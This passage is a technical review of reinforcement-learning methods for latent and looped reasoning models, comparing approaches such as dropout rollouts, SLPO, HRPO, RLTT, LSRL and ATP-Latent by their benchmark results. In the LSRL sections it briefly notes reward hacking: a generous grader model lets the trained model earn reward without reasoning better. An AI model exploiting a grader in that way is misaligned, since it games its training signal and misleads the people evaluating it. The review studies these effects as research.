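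According to Jung, LEPO (latent reasoning policy optimization, 2026) also gets its randomness from Gumbel noise and applies the policy gradient directly to the latent trajectory. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with GRPO on written tokens. LEPO scored lower than GRPO on GSM8K with a one-billion-parameter Llama model (40.56% against 45.56%), but higher on AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, with a three-billion-parameter model (27.03% against 24.14%).

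### One dropout mask per rollout

Adding noise to word weights works for soft tokens, but Coconut bypasses the vocabulary and feeds hidden states back into the model. Jung adds randomness to the network rather than to those vectors, using dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units, here each with a probability of 0.1. Jung draws one pattern of switched-off units, called a mask, for each rollout and keeps it through all six latent steps. The 32 rollouts for a problem therefore run on 32 slightly different networks, which can reach different answers.

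Jung's program stores the random seed for each mask and uses it to recreate the mask during the update. Otherwise, training would compute a gradient for a different hidden path from the one that received the reward.

With dropout, the update uses only the probabilities of the answer's tokens, because a latent step has no probability of its own. Backpropagation runs from these probabilities through the latent steps under the replayed mask, so the latent states change in whatever way makes a successful answer more probable. This requires backpropagating through a long chain of steps, which Gaussian noise avoids.

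Jung proves that, at the start of each update, the reward part of the gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the average reward over all dropout masks. It is $1 - 1/K$ times as large, where $K$ is the number of rollouts, or about 0.97 times here. The proof requires that GRPO not divide by the standard deviation. It also covers only the network with dropout on, whereas the finished model runs with dropout off.

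Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K from 27.29% to 29.01%, a gain of 1.72 points, although Jung's discussion gives the gain as 2.03. The same Qwen model scored 62.47% before latent-reasoning training, so reinforcement learning recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost through the Coconut curriculum. On SVAMP, an easier set of word problems, it raised the score from 41.67% to 44.00%, above the original model's 43.00%.

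The model may also have practised on altered versions of its test questions. Jung's 72,000 training problems include the 1,319 in GSM8K-hard, which You and colleagues describe as a variant of the GSM8K test with larger numbers. This overlap would not explain the gain on another set, MultiArith, from 61.67% to 64.67%.

Jung's most transferable finding concerns the KL penalty, which is meant to stop the model drifting from its reference copy. For each token, a common version of the penalty is

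$$k(r) = e^{r} - r - 1, \qquad r = \log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$$

Because $e^r$ can become enormous, programmers often cap $r$ at a limit such as 5. But once $r$ passes the cap, the penalty stops growing and its gradient is zero, so it no longer pulls back a token that has become 150 times more probable than in the reference copy. Jung found that a few such tokens kept drifting and eventually made the whole model drift too, and describes this as a dominant sign of approaching collapse. The remedy is to continue the penalty as a straight line beyond the cap, so that its gradient never vanishes but cannot explode either. Since this is a fault in how programs compute the penalty, it could also affect models that reason in words.

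### A stand-in for the missing probability

You et al. also use dropout to vary the hidden path, but they want a probability for each latent step so that they can use the reward to adjust it directly. They can't calculate the true probability because dropout gives a separate possible next state for each mask, and no convenient formula describes how these states are distributed. Their method, surrogate latent policy optimization (SLPO), fits a simple distribution to them instead.

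At each latent step, training runs the model $K$ more times from the same starting point with different masks. It computes the mean $\mu$ of the resulting states and a single variance $\sigma^2$ for their spread. It then scores the state $h$ that the rollout actually used as if a Gaussian had produced it:

$$\log \tilde{\pi}_\theta(h) = -\frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{\lVert h - \mu \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

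Here $d$ is the number of dimensions. Butt and colleagues also use the second term, and a positive advantage again pulls the mean towards the successful state. The first term now matters too, because the spread depends on the model's parameters. SLPO sets a minimum variance because training could otherwise raise the score without limit by centring the distribution on the state and shrinking its spread towards zero.

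The obvious worry is that a gradient from the wrong distribution may not raise the reward. You and colleagues prove a conditional reassurance:

$$\lVert g_{\text{surrogate}} - g_{\text{true}} \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[A^2]}\;\varepsilon$$

$A$ is the advantage, and $\varepsilon$ is the typical difference between the gradient of the stand-in's log-probability and that of the real one. If the surrogate gradient is longer than this gap, a small enough step in its direction raises the expected reward. However, the proof assumes that the real distribution's log-probability changes smoothly with the parameters, which is not strictly true of a distribution over separate points. The main evidence for SLPO is therefore its results.

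SLPO also trains the model to decide when to stop. Before reinforcement learning, You and colleagues cut sampled latent trajectories off at every length from 3 to 12 steps, checked which lengths led to a right answer, and trained a small output to favour those lengths. During reinforcement learning, the reward also adjusts the probability of stopping. After training, the model tended to use more latent steps on problems it failed more often, though the correlation was weak (0.26 on the test set).

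SLPO was tested on Coconut and on CODI, a latent-reasoning model that learns by imitating its own written reasoning. Each came in a GPT-2 version with 124 million parameters and a Llama version with one billion. Average accuracy across three sets of arithmetic problems rose by 0.07 to 2.72 percentage points. The best of these models, the Llama version of CODI, barely changed on GSM8K (55.22% to 55.27%). Gains were larger when the models had several attempts at each problem. The largest in the study was on MultiArith, where the Llama version of Coconut raised its pass@8, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts, from 45.00% to 57.07%.

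SLPO models could take up to 12 latent steps, while the models they started from always took six. The GPT-2 version of CODI averaged 11.74 steps after SLPO training, so the main comparison doesn't separate the effect of the extra steps from the effect of the reward. SLPO also makes training slower. One update took 0.62 seconds with one extra run per latent step and 1.13 seconds with four. The finished model doesn't need these runs.

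### Mixing words with vectors

Another way to get both randomness and exact probabilities is to keep some ordinary words in the reasoning. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, do this at every step. Their method, HRPO, samples a word as usual, then feeds back a blend of that word's embedding $\hat{e}$ and the soft token $h$:

$$e = a \odot \hat{e} + \sqrt{1 - a^2} \odot (i \odot h)$$

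The symbol $\odot$ means that the vectors are multiplied element by element. The model learns the gates $a$ and $i$, which lie between 0 and 1. Training starts with $a$, the word's weight, close to 1. When $a$ is 0.99, for example, the soft token's weight is at most 0.14. The first inputs are therefore similar to those the model was already trained on, and the soft token's weight increases as training continues.

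The sampled word provides the randomness, and its probability goes into the policy gradient. The blended vector needs no separate probability because the sampled word and the model's parameters determine it. But after an update, the model would compute a different blend for the same word, so the old rollout no longer matches the model's behavior. Yue and colleagues therefore use each rollout for only one update.

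In tests without the words, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that fed back only its last hidden state produced nonsense and earned no reward on MATH. When it fed back only soft tokens, its reward kept pace with HRPO's for a few hundred steps, then collapsed and only slowly recovered. HRPO stayed about as stable as GRPO on written tokens.

HRPO beat GRPO by about one point on a group of mathematics and science tests, scoring 61.7% against 60.7% at 1.5 billion parameters and 70.0% against 69.1% at three billion. On factual questions with retrieved documents, its lead over GRPO was larger for the smaller model (33.7% against 26.1%), though PPO came closer, at 30.7%.

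Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, alternate between words and vectors instead of blending them. Their models have 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and can run Python code and search the web, which requires text. When the model writes a special marker, it switches to latent mode. A small adapter, HybridLink, then converts each last hidden state $h$ into the next input:

$$e = h + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h)$$

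In this formula, $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, not the size of any noise. Latent mode ends when the adapter's output is closer to a closing marker's embedding than to any other token's.

Training has a supervised stage and a reinforcement stage. For the supervised stage, Zou and colleagues took 54,000 written solutions and marked the steps the model should carry out in latent mode. The model first learns to produce the markers. Next, they freeze the model and train only the adapter, so that its outputs match the embeddings of the words it is replacing. Finally, they train the model and adapter together, with the adapter's own outputs as inputs, because the model will have to rely on those outputs when it is used. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 62.4% on MATH-500 after learning the markers, 73.8% after the adapter was trained alone and 84.2% after the joint training, compared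 with 83.8% for ordinary training on written solutions.

Reinforcement learning then uses 13,000 problems, with eight rollouts each. The reward depends on a correct answer and valid formatting, with a bonus for using both tools. Only the written tokens have probabilities, so the update applies only to them. It reuses the latent vectors recorded during the rollout without changing them, and the adapter stays frozen.

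The reward can thus directly influence when the model enters latent mode, because the opening marker is a written token. It affects the vectors less directly. The recorded vectors are fixed inputs, so the gradient leaves out how a different vector would have changed the later text. The vectors still change, because the same parameters produce both vectors and words. Zou and colleagues also split each batch of rollouts into eight parts and update the model after each one. By the last part, the model would no longer produce exactly the recorded vectors. Yue and colleagues avoid this mismatch by using fresh rollouts for every update.

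*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) describes a similar method, Switch-GRPO, which also feeds back real hidden states but computes probability ratios only for text. The paper's reason is that a fed-back hidden state has no usable density. This is true of the state as the model computes it, but adding Gaussian noise would give it one.

On mathematics, the hybrid models did slightly better than models trained with GRPO on text alone. They scored 84.6% against 82.0% on MATH-500 at eight billion parameters, and 88.2% against 87.4% at 14 billion. The average 95% confidence interval on the mathematics tests was ±3.8 points, so these gaps could be due to chance. The difference was much larger on GAIA, a set of questions that call for tools such as web search. There the smaller hybrid model scored 43.7% against 32.0%, and the larger scored 52.4% against 36.9%. Part of this gain came from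 the tool bonus, since the smaller model scored 38.8% without it. The hybrid models also wrote 2.7 times fewer text tokens.

To test whether the latent vectors mattered, Zou and colleagues changed them while the model solved MATH-500 problems. Substituting vectors from a different problem cut the eight-billion-parameter model's score from 84.6% to 44.8%, but replacing each vector with the embedding of its nearest word cut it only to 82.6%. The supervised stage had trained the adapter to imitate word embeddings, and the adapter's outputs evidently stayed close to them. It therefore seems that a sequence of ordinary words could carry most of the information these vectors contribute.

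### Comparing the methods

The gains in this table come from different models, tests and baselines, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Method | Source of randomness | Does the latent step have an exact probability? | Model size | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tokens, Butt and colleagues | Gaussian noise on embeddings | Yes | 3B–8B | Similar to written-token training at greedy pass@1; up to several points better at pass@32 on Llama |
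| SofT-GRPO, Zheng and colleagues | Gumbel noise on word weights | Yes, for the noisy word scores | 1.5B–7B | +0.13 points at pass@1 and +2.19 at pass@32 over GRPO on words |
| LEPO, as tested by You and colleagues | Gumbel noise | Gumbel noise has a known density | 1B and 3B | −5.00 points on GSM8K and +2.89 on AMC 2023 against GRPO on words |
| Dropout-GRPO, Jung | One dropout mask per rollout | No | 1.5B | +1.72 points on GSM8K over Coconut |
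| SLPO, You and colleagues | Dropout | No, a fitted Gaussian stands in | 124M and 1B | +0.07 to +2.72 points in average accuracy over the starting model |
| HRPO, Yue and colleagues | Sampled words | Only the sampled word does | 1.5B and 3B | About +1 point on mathematics and science over GRPO |
| Hybrid Reasoning Agents, Zou and colleagues | Sampled words between latent passages | Only the written tokens do | 4B–14B | +0.8 to +2.6 points on MATH-500 and +11.7 to +15.5 on GAIA over GRPO |

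You et al. compared four of these methods on the same Llama models, using a version of SLPO adapted to soft tokens. The scores are pass@1.

| Training | GSM8K (1B) | MATH-500 (1B) | AMC 2023 (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 37.30% | 21.10% | 21.48% |
| GRPO on written tokens | 45.56% | 25.80% | 24.14% |
| Soft tokens with Gaussian noise | 44.96% | 22.40% | 20.55% |
| HRPO | 33.32% | 18.20% | 17.50% |
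| LEPO | 40.56% | 24.80% | 27.03% |
| SLPO | 46.70% | 27.20% | 32.50% |

SLPO scores highest on every test, but its own developers ran the comparison. Its margin over ordinary GRPO is between one and two points on the two 1B tests. The margin is larger on AMC 2023, but that test has only 40 problems. The comparison was also designed around soft-token inference, while Butt and colleagues found that their models did best with written tokens. HRPO scored below the untrained model on all three tests, although Yue and colleagues had found it better than GRPO on Qwen models of similar size. Results for these methods may therefore depend heavily on the base model and the training set-up.

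## Which latent steps get the credit when only the answer is checked?

A reward for a correct answer is a single number, which training has to divide among all the steps that led to the answer. Suppose a model works out the 36 in the egg problem in its second latent state, then subtracts 5 wrongly and answers 32. The rollout fails, so GRPO gives every step the same negative advantage, including the correct multiplication. These errors in credit average out over many rollouts, but longer trajectories require more rollouts.

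Written steps give training more information for assigning credit than latent steps do. Sullivan and Koller prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with an answer-only reward is equivalent to training with process rewards estimated from the sampled outcomes. These estimates depend on several rollouts sharing a step and then diverging. Noisy latent vectors almost never repeat exactly, so latent rollouts don't allow this comparison.

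Looped models have a different problem. Ouro makes a random choice only when it picks a word, so two rollouts with the same text so far also have the same latent states. Comparing their rewards can show which next word did better, but not which loop helped. The reward reaches the loops only through the word. GRPO adjusts the probability that the last loop gave to that word, and backpropagation carries the adjustment back through the earlier loops. With four loops, and leaving out the paths through other positions in the text, the signal at the first latent state $h^{(1)}$ is a product:

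$$\frac{\partial \log P^{(4)}}{\partial h^{(1)}} = \frac{\partial \log P^{(4)}}{\partial h^{(4)}} \cdot \frac{\partial h^{(4)}}{\partial h^{(3)}} \cdot \frac{\partial h^{(3)}}{\partial h^{(2)}} \cdot \frac{\partial h^{(2)}}{\partial h^{(1)}}$$

Here $P^{(4)}$ is the probability of the sampled word after the fourth loop. The first loop would receive an eighth of the signal if each of the last three factors halved it, and eight times the signal if each doubled it. Zhu and colleagues suspect that such compounding caused the sudden jumps in error when they pretrained Ouro with eight loops, and they cut the number to four.

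### Why Ouro gained so little

Zhu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on Ouro after fine-tuning it on 8.3 million examples, mostly mathematics and code. They used GRPO and a variant called DAPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, and neither significantly improved the model.

They mainly blame Ouro's exit gate, which lets the model stop looping early on easy words. Reinforcement learning needs many rollouts, and the software that generates them quickly is designed for models that use the same amount of computation for every word. To work around this, they first ran all four loops for every word and worked out afterwards where the gate would have stopped the model. The update then used the predictions up to that loop, although the fourth loop had produced the words. Training with this mismatch did not improve performance.

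Their second attempt used four loops in both the rollouts and the updates, with no early exit. Training ran normally, but the model still did no better than before, so early exit cannot explain this result. Zhu and colleagues suggest that small models may have little left to gain from reinforcement learning after so much fine-tuning.

Later runs of GRPO on Ouro produced small gains. In *Recurrent Self-Improvement*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) raised the 2.6-billion-parameter model's average score on three years of AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, from 55.49% to 56.60%. In *Beyond the Last Loop*, Zhang (2026) raised the 1.4-billion-parameter model's average score on five mathematics tests from 61.15% to 62.32%.

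Williams and Tureci offer another explanation, arguing that GRPO fails on looped models because it rewards only the last latent state, although the model reasons over several. The reward does enter only at the last state, but, as Wang and colleagues note, GRPO's gradients pass through all the loops. The disagreement is therefore about whether the signal that reaches the early loops is good enough. A more direct signal should help even a heavily fine-tuned model if it isn't, but not if the model has little left to learn.

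### Crediting every loop

Williams and Tureci's method, RLTT (Reward Latent Thought Trajectories), uses the predictions that Ouro can make after every loop. The model writes its answer as usual, with each word drawn from the last loop. Training then looks up the probability that each loop gave to the word the model actually wrote, and uses all of them in the update:

$$g = \frac{\hat{A}}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{4}\omega_t\,\nabla_\theta \log P_j^{(t)}$$

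Here $g$ is one rollout's contribution to the update, and training averages these contributions over all rollouts. The rollout has $n$ words and advantage $\hat{A}$. $P_j^{(t)}$ is the probability that loop $t$ assigned to word $j$, and the weights $\omega_t$ sum to 1. Putting all the weight on the last loop gives an ordinary policy gradient.

Williams and Tureci tried three ways of setting the weights. Uniform weighting gives every loop the same weight. Progressive weighting makes $\omega_t$ proportional to $t^\alpha$, so later loops count for more. Exit weighting weights each loop by the gate's probability of stopping there.

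Suppose the model writes "36" in a successful rollout with an advantage of +1, and the probabilities of "36" at the four loops are 0.05, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. The exit weights below are made up for the example.

| | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 3 | Loop 4 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of "36" | −3.00 | −1.61 | −0.69 | −0.22 | |
| Last loop only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.22 |
| Uniform weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.38 |
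| Progressive weights, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| Exit weights | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.71 |

Training raises the weighted sum most easily by improving the worst predictions. When a loop's score for a word rises, the log-probability rises at a rate of one minus the word's probability. With uniform weights, the gradient on the score for "36" is 0.25 × 0.95, or about 0.24, at loop 1, but only 0.25 × 0.20, or 0.05, at loop 4. An ordinary policy gradient would apply a gradient of 0.20 at loop 4, which would reach the earlier loops only through backpropagation.

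This strengthens the signal in the early loops. But the policy gradient formula requires words sampled from the distribution it adjusts, and in RLTT all the words come from the last loop. The terms for loops 1 to 3 therefore don't estimate how the expected reward would change. They train the early loops to give the last loop's words more probability when the answer was right and less when it was wrong.

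Williams and Tureci used exit weights to train Ouro on the MATH problems for 140 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. The first three columns below show their results for the 2.6-billion-parameter model. The last column shows Zhu and colleagues' earlier results for the same model without reinforcement learning. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and BeyondAIME is similar to AIME but harder.

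| Test | No RL | GRPO | RLTT | No RL, as measured by Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.6% | 79.0% | 86.0% | – |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 64.7% |
| BeyondAIME | 5.0% | 6.0% | 16.0% | 39.0% |
| GPQA | 18.7% | 19.7% | 38.4% | 52.7% |

RLTT solved ten of the thirty AIME 2024 problems, and GRPO solved five. Averages over ten random seeds were similar (32.3% against 17.7%), so the gap was not due to a lucky run. With the smaller model, RLTT led by 3.8 points on MATH-500 and by three problems on AIME 2024.

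### How much of the gain survives longer answers

The last column of that table is a reason for caution, because on three of the tests the model scored far higher before any reinforcement learning than after RLTT. Wang and colleagues also measured 62.08% on AIME 2024 for the model before reinforcement learning.

The difference is probably due to answer length. Ouro's reasoning models write long answers, and Williams and Tureci capped them at between 512 and 3,072 tokens, depending on the test. A model that doesn't finish within the cap gets no marks. RLTT taught the model to write shorter answers, so it finished more often. GRPO had the higher cap in the MATH-500 comparison, 3,072 tokens to RLTT's 2,048, but its answers were longer still.

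Williams and Tureci also tested MATH-500 with the same cap for every model:

| Cap (tokens) | No RL | GRPO | RLTT | RLTT's lead over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 38.4% | 42.4% | 78.4% | 36.0 points |
| 2,048 | 67.8% | 71.6% | 86.0% | 14.4 points |
| 3,072 | 75.6% | 79.0% | 87.4% | 8.4 points |
| 4,096 | 79.6% | 80.8% | 89.8% | 9.0 points |

About three quarters of RLTT's lead disappears as the cap rises from 1,024 to 3,072 tokens. The remaining nine points do not shrink at the next increase, so RLTT may have improved something besides length. But the untrained model was still gaining four points with each extra thousand tokens when the test ended. Zhu and colleagues measured 90.85% on MATH-500 for Ouro's base model, before its reasoning fine-tuning. Their test differed in other ways, but their result suggests that the model could already solve about as many of these problems before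 RLTT as after it.

On GSM8K, RLTT's lead over GRPO nearly disappeared when GRPO had a higher token limit. RLTT scored 94.0% with a limit of 512 tokens. GRPO scored 59.7% in one comparison, apparently with the same limit, and 93.9% with a limit of 3,072.

Shorter answers take less compute to generate, but it is less clear why RLTT produces them. Williams and Tureci note that the reward did not favour brevity, but their rollouts stopped at 2,048 tokens, so an answer that ran over earned nothing. GRPO training had the same incentive but shortened answers less. Williams and Tureci also offer a proof that RLTT leads to answers no longer than GRPO's. The proof assumes that training trades correctness against a penalty for uncertainty that grows with every word, and that this penalty is at least as high under RLTT. The reward they used contains no such penalty, so the proof illustrates their explanation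 but does not establish it.

Zhang tested RLTT with a much higher limit on answer length, 16,384 tokens, using Williams and Tureci's released code to train Ouro's 1.4-billion-parameter model for 100 steps. The model's average score on five mathematics tests fell from 61.15% to 50.16%, and it did worse than the untrained model on every test. The entropy of the first loop's predictions, which measures how widely they spread over different words, fell from 1.68 to 0.38, compared with 1.70 after GRPO. By the end of RLTT training, all four loops had nearly the same low entropy, as one would expect if the early loops were learning to copy the last.

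This is strong evidence against RLTT as a general remedy, but it comes from a single run in a paper that proposes a competing method. Zhang also left out the KL penalty that Williams and Tureci used, and trained the exit gate along with the rest of the model.

Training the gate may have mattered. In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) let the reward adjust the exit weights of another looped model, and the probability of stopping at the last loop fell from 0.29 to 0.03. This can happen because training can raise its objective by moving weight to the early loops without changing any words. In the example above, for a failed rollout with an advantage of −1, moving all the weight from loop 4 to loop 1 raises the objective from 0.22 to 3.00. As the weights shifted in the paper's run, answers grew until three quarters of them hit the length limit, and the average reward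 fell from 0.69 to 0.23. In a second run, Marchenko and colleagues stopped the reward from adjusting the weights, and the gate held steady. MATH-500 accuracy rose from 25.8% to 74.6%, though they had also changed several other settings.

Marchenko and colleagues' other experiments support the idea that Ouro had little left to gain. They applied RLTT to a 1.4-billion-parameter looped model they had trained themselves. When the model could solve about 30% of its practice problems, RLTT raised its GSM8K accuracy from 35.3% to 47.3%. A more fully trained version already solved about 77% of its practice problems, and RLTT left its MATH accuracy about the same (55.7% before, 55.2% after). More of this version's groups contained only correct answers, and such groups provide no training signal, however many loops share the credit. In four more runs at Williams and Tureci's learning rate, the model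 barely changed. None of the six runs had a matching GRPO run, so the 12-point gain shows that reinforcement learning can help a looped model, but it doesn't show that crediting every loop caused the improvement.

### Predicting the word is not causing the success

RLTT gives every loop the same advantage and sets the loops' weights by rule or by the gate, so even where it helps, it does not identify which loops deserve the credit. Changing the weights made little difference in Williams and Tureci's tests. On AIME 2024, the model solved eleven problems with uniform weights, ten with exit weights and nine with progressive weights. Williams and Tureci interpret this as robustness, but it also suggests that the gain doesn't come from identifying the useful loops.

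RLTT credits early loops for predicting the right word. An early loop can do this without affecting the answer, as when the word is "the" and any of the loops could have supplied it. It can also do essential work without predicting the word. Suppose Ouro has to write the answer to the egg problem straight away, and it works out 36 in its first loop and subtracts 5 in its second. The second loop depends on the first loop's state, but that state would give "31" a low probability. RLTT would push the first loop to predict "31", which could damage a useful intermediate result.

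Williams and Tureci looked for signs of this damage by comparing the latent states after each loop with the final ones on thirty AIME problems, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. With RLTT, the score was 0.85 after the first loop, 0.87 after the second and 0.98 after the third. They conclude that the early loops had not collapsed into copies of the last. After two loops, the RLTT model also scored 81.2% on MATH-500, against 66.2% for GRPO, so its early loops had become better at producing answers on their own. That comparison has the same problem with length as the others. It also doesn't show how much the early loops contribute when all four run. Testing that would require changing an early state and seeing whether the answer changes.

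Their measurement of the training signal has a similar gap, because they took it at the last loop's predictions and it doesn't directly show whether the early loops received a better signal. They compared how consistent the gradient was across eight rollouts of the same problem. RLTT's gradient was more consistent on AIME 2024 and BeyondAIME, about as consistent on MATH-500 and less consistent on GSM8K.

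Training can also improve the early loops without any reward. Wang and colleagues had Ouro write answers from its second loop, then trained that loop to match the fourth loop's predictions for the same text. The loops share their weights, so the fourth loop changed as well. With the 2.6-billion-parameter model, the average over three years of AIME rose from 55.49% to 59.37%, and to 62.36% when the fourth-loop teacher was updated at every step. Both versions did better on average than GRPO and RLTT. Some of RLTT's benefit may therefore come from early loops learning to imitate the last one, and not from the reward.

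Zhang's method, ELGO, keeps GRPO and also trains the last loop to favour words whose probability rose between the first loop and the last. This gives every word its own signal, even when all the rewards in a group are equal. ELGO averaged 64.20% on Zhang's five tests.

### Grading the text at each depth

RLTT spreads one reward over all the loops. In *LSRL*, Ren (2025) tried to score each loop separately, using Huginn with eight loops. For each rollout, the model's output layers turn the latent state after every loop into a passage of text. GPT-4.1 nano reads the eight passages and gives each two scores from 0 to 2, one for reasoning quality and one for progress since the previous passage. The grader's instructions include the correct answer, and the progress score depends largely on whether a passage has reached it.

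Ren rescales the scores within each group of eight rollouts, so that they run from 0 to 1. The reward for depth $k$ is the average of the rescaled quality score $\hat{q}_k$ and progress score $\hat{p}_k$, and the rollout's total reward is

$$R = 0.7 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{answer correct}] + 0.3\sum_{k=1}^{8} 0.99^{\,k-1}\,\frac{\hat{q}_k + \hat{p}_k}{2}$$

The formula gives most of the weight to the intermediate passages, although Ren describes it as giving most of the weight to the answer. The sum over eight depths can reach 7.73, so the intermediate passages can add up to 2.32 to the reward, while a correct answer adds 0.7. A rollout with a wrong answer and depth scores of 0.8 would get 1.85, more than the 1.63 for one with the right answer and depth scores of 0.4. Unless the code divides the sum by the number of depths, training could reinforce the wrong answer over the right one.

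The formula also adds the eight judgements together before GRPO uses them. If the third passage is nonsense and the other seven are good, the rollout still gets a high reward, and training reinforces all of it. Zhang notes that the gradient starts only from the output at the final depth. LSRL therefore judges every depth but doesn't credit each one separately.

Ren trained on 500 GSM8K problems and updated only 0.17% of the model's parameters, using small add-on matrices (a technique called LoRA).

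| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 loops, no RL | 13.49% | 5.61% | 24.07% |
| 8 loops, reward for the answer only | 14.54% | 6.32% | 24.62% |
| 8 loops, LSRL | 17.76% | 6.94% | 26.13% |
| 32 loops, no RL | 24.87% | 11.24% | 27.97% |

LSRL raised accuracy by 4.27 points on GSM8K and 2.06 on MathQA, a set of multi-step arithmetic questions. Rewarding only the answer accounts for 1.05 of the GSM8K points, so the grader's scores seem to have added the other 3.22. Running the untrained model for 32 loops instead of eight helped much more, but it takes four times the computation per word. With only four loops, LSRL scored 8.59% on GSM8K and the untrained model 8.36%. Ren suggests that such shallow states contain too little reasoning to grade.

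One of Ren's examples asks for the profit from turning 30 trees into tables, with 25 planks per tree, 15 planks per table, a price of $300 per table and $3,000 in labour costs. After the first loop, the untrained model's passage is off-topic filler, while the LSRL model has already calculated the correct number of planks, 750. After the third, the LSRL model applies the $300 table price to each plank and gets a profit of $222,000. By the eighth, it has the right answer, $12,000. Ren acknowledges that the grader sometimes scores errors like the one at the third loop too generously, which gives the model a way to earn reward without reasoning better.

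### What each method costs

RLTT's only judge is the program that checks the answer, but it has to store every loop's probabilities, so Williams and Tureci had to halve the number of tokens each of their four graphics processors handled at once. Training was still faster than with GRPO, at 49 hours against 54, because the answers were shorter. Wang and colleagues warn that the memory needed grows with the number of loops, which makes long rollouts difficult.

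LSRL ran on a single GPU, but it also relies on many calls to GPT-4.1 nano. Each update uses 32 problems with eight rollouts each, and the model writes 2,048 intermediate passages in total. GPT-4.1 nano reads each rollout's passages twice to reduce random variation and checks the final answer separately, which takes 768 calls per update.

| | GRPO | RLTT | LSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a score | The answer | The answer | The answer and the text at each of eight depths |
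| Advantages per rollout | One | One | One |
| Where the gradient starts | Last loop | Every loop | Last loop |
| Outside model | None | None | GPT-4.1 nano |
| Main extra cost | – | Memory for every loop's probabilities | Writing and grading the intermediate text |

Unlike RLTT, LSRL depends on a grader model, GPT-4.1 nano. If the grader scores a passage wrongly, the error goes into the reward, and the model may learn to write what the grader scores highly. A learned scorer applied directly to the vectors would avoid decoding them and calling an outside model, though it could also be wrong. RLTT instead needs each loop's prediction to be meaningful. Ouro's pretraining ensured this, but Huginn's trained only the final output, so RLTT might not transfer to Huginn.

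Each loop can be given its own reward when the correct next word is known. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoopRPT*, trained Ouro on written solutions to competition problems instead of on its own attempts. They scored each loop by how much more probable it made the solution's next word than a slowly updated copy of the model did, with a deduction for using extra loops. If the copy gave the word a probability of 0.5, loops that gave it 0.05, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80 would score −2.30, −0.92, 0 and +0.47 before the deduction. The 2.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 81.76% to 85.36%. These rewards distinguish one loop from another, but they measure how well each loop predicts somebody else's solution rather than whether it helped the model reach its own.

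## What is a coherence reward, and does adding it to task success help?

LoopRPT scores each loop against a written solution, but most word problems have several good solutions. For example, a problem might ask how much a farmer earns each day if her ducks lay 16 eggs, she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for two dollars each. One solution subtracts 3 and then 4 from 16 and doubles the result. Another adds 3 and 4, subtracts 7 from 16 and doubles the result. Both give 18 dollars, but training a model to imitate the first solution penalises it for producing the second.

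A coherence reward checks whether the model's own steps fit together, without using a reference solution, so different routes to the answer can earn the full reward. The main example for latent states is ATP-Latent (active latent planning), which Zheng and Lee introduced in *Beyond Imitation*. They argue that imitating one arbitrary solution leads to worse latent states. They also note that latent-reasoning models sometimes jump straight from the question to the answer, which makes the latent states useless. They expect a reward for consistent steps to discourage this.

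### Making the latent states readable

ATP-Latent uses two copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, one to reason and one to decode. Zheng and Lee trained them on GSM8K-Aug, a set of 385,000 word problems whose solutions are lists of equations. They used 80% of the problems for supervised training and the other 20% for reinforcement learning. The supervised stage follows a curriculum like Coconut's, with two latent states replacing each written equation.

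In Coconut, each latent state is a fixed result of the calculation before it. ATP-Latent draws it from a distribution instead, using a variational autoencoder, a standard design for learning vectors that a decoder can read. At latent step $t$, the model predicts a mean $\mu_{t,i}$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_{t,i}$ for each number $i$ in the vector, then adds Gaussian noise $\varepsilon_{t,i}$:

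$$l_{t,i} = \mu_{t,i} + \sigma_{t,i}\,\varepsilon_{t,i}$$

The decoder has to recover the written equation from the noisy vector. The noise turns each equation into many slightly different vectors, so the decoder learns to map nearby vectors to the same equation. The model could make this easier by shrinking the noise to zero, but a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 discourages that.

The noise helps reinforcement learning in two ways. It gives each latent step an exact probability density, using the same Gaussian formula as Butt and colleagues, except that the model sets the size of the noise itself. It also makes exploration safer than in Zhao and colleagues' dialogue system, because ATP-Latent starts by exploring a region its decoder was trained on, though further training can still move the latent states out of that region.

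The decoder reads only the two latent states of one step, not the question or the other steps, so it can get the numbers of a particular problem only from those states. If it also read the question, it might write a sensible equation without using the latent states, and the score would then partly measure the decoder's own ability.

ATP-Latent also has a stop head, a small network that outputs the probability of stopping after each latent state. Reinforcement learning trains it too. The update multiplies the density of each latent state by the probability of continuing, or by the probability of stopping if the state is the last one. Coconut instead always takes the number of steps its user sets. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for different limits on the number of steps, with two latent states per step. SIM-CoT is a version of Coconut that also trains a decoder to recover each written step.

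| Steps allowed | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 25.2% | 35.6% | 33.8% | 26.5% | 12.7% |
| SIM-CoT | 19.6% | 35.9% | 31.3% | 25.3% | 15.1% |
| ATP-Latent, before reinforcement learning | 12.4% | 34.0% | 39.7% | 40.0% | 40.2% |
| ATP-Latent | 13.8% | 36.4% | 42.2% | 42.3% | 42.4% |

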